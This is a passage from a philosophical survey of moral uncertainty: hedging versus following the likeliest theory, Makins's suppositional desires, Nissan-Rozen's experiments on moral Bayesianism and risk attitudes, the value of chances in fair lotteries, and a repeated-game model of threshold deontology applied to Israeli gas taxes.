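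In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue for hedging partly by criticizing its rivals, the simplest of which is to follow the theory one thinks most likely. Suppose Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 0.6 confidence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it, so she follows utilitarianism. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she divides her confidence equally between them. She now has 0.3 confidence in each version, which makes the theory that forbids the killing the most likely at 0.4. She must therefore refrain, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed.

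Choosing the act most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but it still ignores the stakes. In another of their cases, Susan must choose between three treatments and is evenly divided on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters:

| | Chimpanzee welfare has no moral value | It has significant moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | Permissible | Extremely wrong |
| Treatment B | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
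| Treatment C | Extremely wrong | Permissible |

B is certainly wrong, but it seems the sensible choice because A and C each have a 50% chance of being terrible. This is the strongest intuitive evidence for hedging, and Nissan-Rozen has difficulty accommodating it. To explain why B is better than A, we have to say that the slight wrong on one view matters less than the extreme wrong on the other, which is an inter-theoretical comparison. If only comparative judgements count, B is as likely to be worse than A as to be better.

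They argue more generally that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. Moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise, but they think this makes no difference because the same is true of mathematical truths. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. They also imagine someone who is unsure whether chickens are persons, and who can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. They argue that it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat a chicken.

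If some theories are risk-averse, however, the usual formula for hedging has this bizarre result. In Dietrich and Jabarian's example, a person is evenly divided between two risk-averse theories. One option has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other option is a gamble, with an even chance of an outcome that both theories value at 4 or one that both value at 0. Each theory values this gamble at 1. The chances of ending up with 4 or 0 are the same for both options, but Standard Expectationalism values the first, where the uncertainty is moral, at 2 and the second, where it is factual, at 1. The analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty is therefore a reason to reject the standard formula, unless every theory is risk-neutral. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume risk-neutrality to keep the exposition simple. They are open to a risk-averse rule, provided that it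 is also the correct rule for factual uncertainty.

They know that the argument needs comparable amounts. They hold that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and that where they are not, there is still a principled way to put the theories on one scale. A hedger can adopt such a scale as a policy without believing that it measures anything, so Nissan-Rozen's complaint that comparisons have no meaning does not rule the policy out. The hedger still has to explain why she chose that scale and not another.

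### Using the agent's own desires

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the hedger's formula but changes what goes into it. Instead of the amount of value a theory assigns to an act, Makins uses how much the agent would want the act on the supposition that the theory is true. If $d(a \mid T)$ is the strength of that desire, she should maximise

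$$\sum_T P(T)\, d(a \mid T).$$

The change is meant to solve several problems. A theory such as the Ten Commandments forbids certain acts without supplying any numbers, but a person can still imagine that it is true and consider what she would then want. Theories may also measure different kinds of thing, such as welfare and rights, but she doesn't have to convert between their units because every number measures the strength of her own desires. Makins distinguishes this conversion problem from the Scale Problem, which is that a theory's numbers have no fixed unit. The paper's only reference to Nissan-Rozen is in a footnote on the Scale Problem.

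It could also limit what Makins calls swamping, in which an unlikely theory decides a choice because the stakes are so high on that theory. In the paper's example, a lottery winner has 0.6 confidence in a view on which giving the money to family beats giving it to a malaria charity by 60 to 40. On the other view, the charity wins by 1,000 to 10. The usual formula favours the charity by 424 to 40. Under Makins's rule, the lottery winner need not accept a figure as high as 1,000 if the second view would not move them that much.

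Richard Bradley, who supervised Nissan-Rozen's thesis, has argued that comparisons of this kind are confused. He treats a supposition as a standpoint from which a person evaluates options, so she can compare two options from the same standpoint but not from different ones. Makins replies that such comparisons may be difficult but are not meaningless, and uses an example from Bradley's own book, in which a trip to the beach is desirable if the day is sunny but not if it rains. The example is only partly persuasive, because sun and rain change what the trip would be like, whereas a change of moral theory changes the standard for judging it. Makins also points out that we can compare how likely one thing is on one supposition with how likely another is on a different supposition. That comparison is easier to defend, because degrees of belief run from 0 to 1 on every supposition, while strengths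 of desire have no such limits.

If the comparisons do make sense, the proposal handles Bob's case well. If his desires follow ordinary expected utility theory, then his desire for *l* on the supposition that T1 is true is the average of his desires for A and B on that supposition, so it makes no difference whether he reasons by theories or by states. Any caution he takes from T1 appears in how strongly he wants C.

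The drawback is that the rule no longer specifies how much weight each moral theory deserves. Someone who would hardly care about animals even if eating them were gravely wrong can eat meat without being irrational. Makins accepts this, and adds that such a person may still deserve moral criticism. But the agent in Nissan-Rozen's article wants to do what is morally right, so she needs to know how strongly to care about an act's wrongness on one theory compared with its benefits on another. If he is right about the missing unit, she cannot learn this from the theories.

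## Experiments and later papers on risk, fairness and policy

A morally uncertain person still has degrees of belief in moral judgements even if amounts of value can't be compared. Nissan-Rozen defended such degrees of belief in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* (2017), where he introduced the term "moral Bayesianism". He later worked with two psychologists to test whether people's moral confidence behaves like a probability.

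### The 2017 argument

Someone who holds every moral judgement either fully or not at all, he argued, has no sensible way to revise her judgements. Suppose she ranks act *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, and then meets an argument that convinces her that *c* is better than *a*. Something else in her ranking has to change too, and three requirements on the change seem reasonable:

- An argument for a judgement she already holds changes nothing.
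- A convincing argument for a new judgement makes her adopt it.
- If two arguments are compatible, it makes no difference which she hears first.

No rule meets all three. Suppose she also hears an argument that *a* is better than *b*. If she hears it first, it changes nothing, so she ends up with the ranking that the argument for *c* over *a* would have produced by itself. If she hears it second, she must end up ranking *a* above *b*. The order can't matter, so the argument for *c* over *a* must by itself produce the ranking *c*, *a*, *b*. But if the extra argument had been that *b* is better than *c*, the same steps would show that the argument for *c* over *a* must by itself produce the ranking *b*, *c*, *a*.

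A person with degrees of belief avoids the problem because an argument for something she already thinks likely can still make her more confident. The order of the arguments also doesn't matter if each one multiplies the odds she gives to a judgement by a fixed amount. Someone who starts at 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) and hears one argument that multiplies the odds by 4 and another that multiplies them by 1.5 ends at 0.6, whichever she hears first. Nissan-Rozen relies on a 1978 result by the philosopher Hartry Field, which covers many kinds of evidence but not all.

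The theorem shows that a bare ranking contains too little information to determine how it should be revised, but not that the missing information has to be a probability. A person might instead track how firmly she holds each judgement, using a scale that breaks the rules of probability. Nissan-Rozen anticipates this reply and is inclined to count such a scale as an unorthodox version of Bayesianism, which makes his conclusion easier to defend but weaker. He assumes without argument that moral degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

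Two of his other papers also concern how opinions should respond to evidence. In *A pragmatic argument against equal weighting* (2019), he and Levi Spectre argue against the view that someone who disagrees with an equally good judge should give both opinions the same weight. *Triangulation, incommensurability, and conditionalization* (2024), written with Amir Liron, connects triangulation (using several methods to test one claim) with conditionalization (the standard Bayesian rule for updating degrees of belief on new evidence).

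### Testing moral Bayesianism

In *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism* (2024), Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril studied how people's confidence in moral judgements behaves. Nissan-Rozen had defined moral Bayesianism in 2017 as a view about beliefs. The 2024 definition covers only the probabilistic structure of moral confidence, so a philosopher who denies that moral judgements are beliefs could also accept the view.

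The researchers used finite additivity as their test because the other two rules of probability do little more than set the scale. Suppose a guest is certain that she will be served either tea or coffee. If she is 70% confident that it will be tea, she should be 30% confident that it will be coffee. But she may want each drink very much, or want neither. Her desire for "tea or coffee" should lie between her desire for tea and her desire for coffee, not equal their sum.

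Each participant rated only one side of a dilemma. One person planning a trip would rate how strongly she believed she would go to India, and another would rate how strongly she believed she would go to South America. Participants answered by moving a slider between "Not at all" and "Very much", which the researchers converted to a number from 0 to 100. The researchers added the average ratings for the two sides and measured how far the sum was from 100. If India averaged 62 and South America 45, the departure from additivity would be 7.

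This design stops participants from adjusting their answers to add up to 100, but it tests group averages instead of individuals. If half the participants would give each side 90 and the other half would give each side 10, both averages would be 50. The group would look perfectly additive, even though each participant's two answers would add up to either 180 or 20.

Study 1, with 389 participants and 76 non-moral dilemmas, tested whether the measure can distinguish beliefs from desires. Desires departed from additivity significantly more than beliefs did, so the measure can distinguish the two. The importance of a dilemma made no detectable difference.

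Study 2 added moral judgements. Its 355 participants each answered questions about only one of the three attitudes. The moral dilemmas included whether a country should admit refugees from Africa or send them back, and the researchers asked how appropriate each course was. These were the average departures:

| Attitude | Mean departure from 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 7.04 | 6.14 |
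| Moral judgement | 10.75 | 7.36 |
| Desire | 16.62 | 10.88 |

Moral judgements were significantly more additive than desires, and not significantly different from beliefs. Because a study can miss a real difference, Cohen and colleagues also tested directly whether moral judgements and beliefs were equivalent. They would have accepted equivalence if 95% of the most plausible values for the difference had fallen in a narrow band around zero. Only 27.7% did, so the test was inconclusive. A separate test also provided no evidence either way.

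They also calculated that the data favoured the hypothesis that moral judgements resemble beliefs over the hypothesis that they resemble desires by a factor of about 9.58. Since the comparison with beliefs was indecisive, most of that factor must come from the evidence that moral judgements differ from desires. The result supports the claim that moral judgements are closer to beliefs than to desires, but not the stronger claim that they are the same as beliefs.

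The wording of the moral question is a bigger worry. It asked to what extent an act was appropriate, so someone who is certain that admitting the refugees is only slightly appropriate might well put the slider near the middle, reporting how good she thinks the act is rather than how confident she is. Also, although a country will either admit the refugees or send them back, a person can consistently think that both policies are acceptable, or that neither is, so her ratings could add up to far more or less than 100.

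Study 3 tested whether desires become more additive when the subject is moral, as they should if people want things to the degree that they judge them right, which is what the Desire as Belief thesis holds. The 717 participants considered 21 moral dilemmas, and each again reported only one type of attitude. Desires were significantly closer to additive than in the first two studies. Others also wanted the statements more when some participants judged them more appropriate, while beliefs about what would happen correlated with neither desires nor judgments of appropriateness.

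The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for the thesis. But a correlation is weaker than the equality the thesis claims. A hedger's desires should also follow her moral judgements, while taking the stakes into account. The researchers note that hedging agrees with the thesis only if moral value has just two levels, permissible and impermissible, so they find the support for the thesis surprising. Study 3 did not measure how much value participants thought was at stake, so it cannot show how far the stakes affected their desires.

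The experiments pose some difficulty for philosophers who deny that moral judgements are beliefs. Nicholas Makins, for example, proposed in 2021 that moral uncertainty is a conflict among a person's moral desires. Anyone who holds such a view needs to explain why the degree of conflict would be roughly additive. But the experiments can't establish that people *ought* to have additive confidence, because people might have it out of habit, or lack it and be wrong. The case for the norm still rests on arguments like the betting argument.

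### Risk as part of the outcome

The other experiment concerns attitudes to risk, which had driven the counter-example against hedging. Philosophers disagree about where such attitudes belong in a theory of choice. The economist Maurice Allais described the classic problem in 1953. A lottery has 100 tickets, and a person chooses between options 1 and 2, and then between options 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
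|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Option 2 | Nothing | £5m | £1m |
| Option 3 | £1m | £1m | Nothing |
| Option 4 | Nothing | £5m | Nothing |

Many people choose 1 and 4. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under both options in each pair, and without those tickets the two pairs are identical. So no way of assigning values to sums of money makes both choices maximise expected value.

One way to defend these people is to change the rule for combining outcomes, for instance by giving the worst outcomes extra weight. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) point out in *What Is Risk Aversion?* that this keeps a person's attitude to risk separate from her desire for concrete goods. The re-individuation approach instead keeps the rule of maximising expected value and describes the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is then a different, worse outcome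 than winning nothing in a lottery one would probably have lost anyway.

Stefánsson and Bradley's own theory belongs to the second group. It allows a person to care about how large her chance of a prize was, even on the supposition that she wins it. If $d$ measures desire, $A$ is winning the prize, $L$ is having a certain chance of it, and $T$ is a claim that is bound to be true, then her desire for the chance, given that she wins, is

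$$d(L \mid A) = d(A \text{ and } L) - d(A) + d(T).$$

In *Attitudes toward risk are complicated* (2022), Nissan-Rozen, Cohen, Maril and Sun Bleicher looked for such desires. They told participants the probability of winning an item and asked how much they wanted to win it, because asking about the desires directly would have assumed that they exist. If the size of the chance stops mattering once the item is won, a higher probability should not strengthen people's desire to win. If anything, it should weaken that desire, because winning improves less on what they already expected.

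Better odds apparently made people want the item more, and the effect was significant in both of the paper's experiments. However, participants who misread the question and rated the gamble instead of the prize would show the same pattern. The researchers therefore removed the extreme cases, two people in the first experiment and one in the second, whose desire was between 5 and 13 times as strong when the odds were good. The effect remained (*F* = 12.24 and 23.26, with *p* < 0.001 in both). A few badly confused people are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but removing outliers does not rule out a milder confusion shared by many.

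The experiments suggest that people care about some of the fine distinctions between outcomes used in the re-individuation approach. This helps to answer the possible objection that these distinctions are invented just to save the theory. But the data can't show whether it is rational to care about them.

*Wanting to know whether* (2025) also uses conditional desire as its main tool. Suppose a patient wants to know whether she is seriously ill, and expects that she is. She can know that she is ill only if she is ill, so the prospect of "knowing that I am or knowing that I'm not" looks bleak to her, yet she still wants to know. Nissan-Rozen argues that the strength of her desire is an average of how much she wants to know the truth given each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. He also draws a consequence for distributive justice.

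### Lotteries and the value of a chance

If chances have value of their own, that might explain why lotteries seem fair. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Tossing a coin has the same total expected benefit as giving the kidney to the first patient on the list, but most people think tossing the coin is better.

Bradley explains this in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* by proposing that chances have diminishing marginal value, so going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. For example, if a chance of $p$ is worth $\sqrt{p}$, giving two patients an even chance each is worth about 1.41 in total, while giving one patient certainty and the other no chance is worth 1.

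John Broome's explanation, which Nissan-Rozen had criticised in his thesis, starts from people's claims. For Broome, fairness concerns how people are treated relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out that, on this view, giving the kidney to nobody is perfectly fair if the claims are equal. The reason to give it to someone must instead be that claims ought to be satisfied.

Nissan-Rozen discussed both accounts in *The Value of Chance and the Satisfaction of Claims* (2019). He examined the assumption that chances have decreasing marginal value and a requirement to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. He argued that this requirement makes it possible to justify lotteries on Broome's account.

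Proportionality alone does not explain why a patient who loses the draw has received anything, but if chances are valuable in themselves, she has. The diminishing value of chances, however, does not guarantee that they will be proportional to the patients' claims. If one patient's claim is twice as strong as the other's, and each chance is weighted by the strength of the claim, the best division under the square-root rule is 80% to 20%, whereas proportionality requires 67% to 33%. Other curves give other divisions, so a hospital that accepts diminishing value still needs a further principle to set the odds.

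This use of Broome's account is more favorable to it than the thesis is, but two of the thesis's objections still apply. Claims may have no common scale, as in the kidney circle, and nearly equal odds still lead to more deaths when one patient's operation is slightly more likely to succeed.

Nissan-Rozen has written with Yonathan Fiat about taking risks on other people's behalf, as a doctor does when drawing lots. PhilPeople's *Hebrew University of Jerusalem Department of Philosophy* page lists their paper, *Risk attitudes when choosing for others*, as forthcoming in *Analysis*. This may be out of date, since the page still lists Nissan-Rozen's 2024 paper with Liron as forthcoming.

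### When a government may change the rules

Two of the later papers concern nudging, which means steering people's choices without removing any options. In *Nudging in the clinic* (2019), David Avitzour and Nissan-Rozen consider the ethics of nudging when doctor and patient see the decision from different points of view. *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's political philosophy* (2024) relates Hurley's work to the view that institutions may nudge people towards better choices.

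In *A contractualist approach to threshold deontology*, Nissan-Rozen, Nisan and Nisan (2026) discuss governments that break their promises. Israel raised its taxes on natural gas after companies made a large discovery in 2009, and more than doubled the state's total share. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that changing the rules during the game damages trust and is immoral. Yet many people also think that a government should not keep a promise if the consequences would be bad enough.

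Threshold deontology is the view that some moral rules hold until breaking them would do enough good. The standard objection is that any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If a person may not kill one to save two, but may kill one to save a thousand, it is hard to say how many lives are enough to justify the killing.

The proposed solution uses a repeated game between a government and an oil or gas company. In an ordinary round, the government's payoffs are:

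| | Company makes an effort | Company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | 3 | 0 |
| High taxes | 4 | 1 |

The company wants to make an effort only if taxes are low. In a single round, the government does better with high taxes whatever the company does, so the company makes no effort and the government gets a payoff of 1. If the game is repeated indefinitely, the company can threaten to respond to a broken promise by never making an effort again, which gives the government a reason to keep taxes low.

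The model then lets the stakes vary. Each round multiplies all payoffs by a random number $x$, with average $\mu$. Breaking the promise gains the government $x$ now and costs it an average of $2\mu$ in each later round. If $\delta$ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, keeping the promise pays as long as

$$x \leq \frac{2\delta\mu}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the limit is 18 times the average stakes. Harsher or more generous arrangements cannot raise it above 27 times the average. Beyond that, the government will choose high taxes in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If such stakes are possible, a norm of never breaking the promise is unstable. But a norm with an exception for extreme cases can be stable, because the company expects the exception and resumes co-operating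 afterwards.

Nissan-Rozen and colleagues argue from stability to morality using an idea from the economist Ken Binmore. They assume that an implicit social contract determines what is right when moral rules conflict, or when a decision depends on comparing benefits between people and no such comparison is possible. A norm can belong to the contract only if it is an equilibrium. A rational company therefore never had an unconditional promise, and cannot complain when the government acts on the exception.

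This also explains why a government may treat two investments with the same expected profit differently. If one has a narrow range of possible profits and the other might bring in an enormous windfall, only the investor in the second had reason to expect the rules to change.

The solution allows a wide range of thresholds. In the paper's main example, where stakes average 1, any threshold from about 0.12 to 17.99 gives an equilibrium. At the bottom of the range, both sides average 1.013 per round, barely more than if they never co-operated. At the top, they average almost 3, the payoff from full co-operation. The paper therefore recommends norms as close as possible to never breaking a promise. This recommendation rests on the benefits of co-operation, since the contract allows the whole range. A norm must also be an equilibrium to be part of the contract, but being one is not sufficient,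 so the model gives stronger grounds for ruling out an unconditional promise than for justifying any particular exception.

The model also fits the Israeli case imperfectly. The company in the game sees the stakes before it decides whether to make an effort, and in an extreme round it makes none. The companies in Israel had already found the gas when the taxes went up. Aumann objected to changing the rules after the investors had taken the risk.
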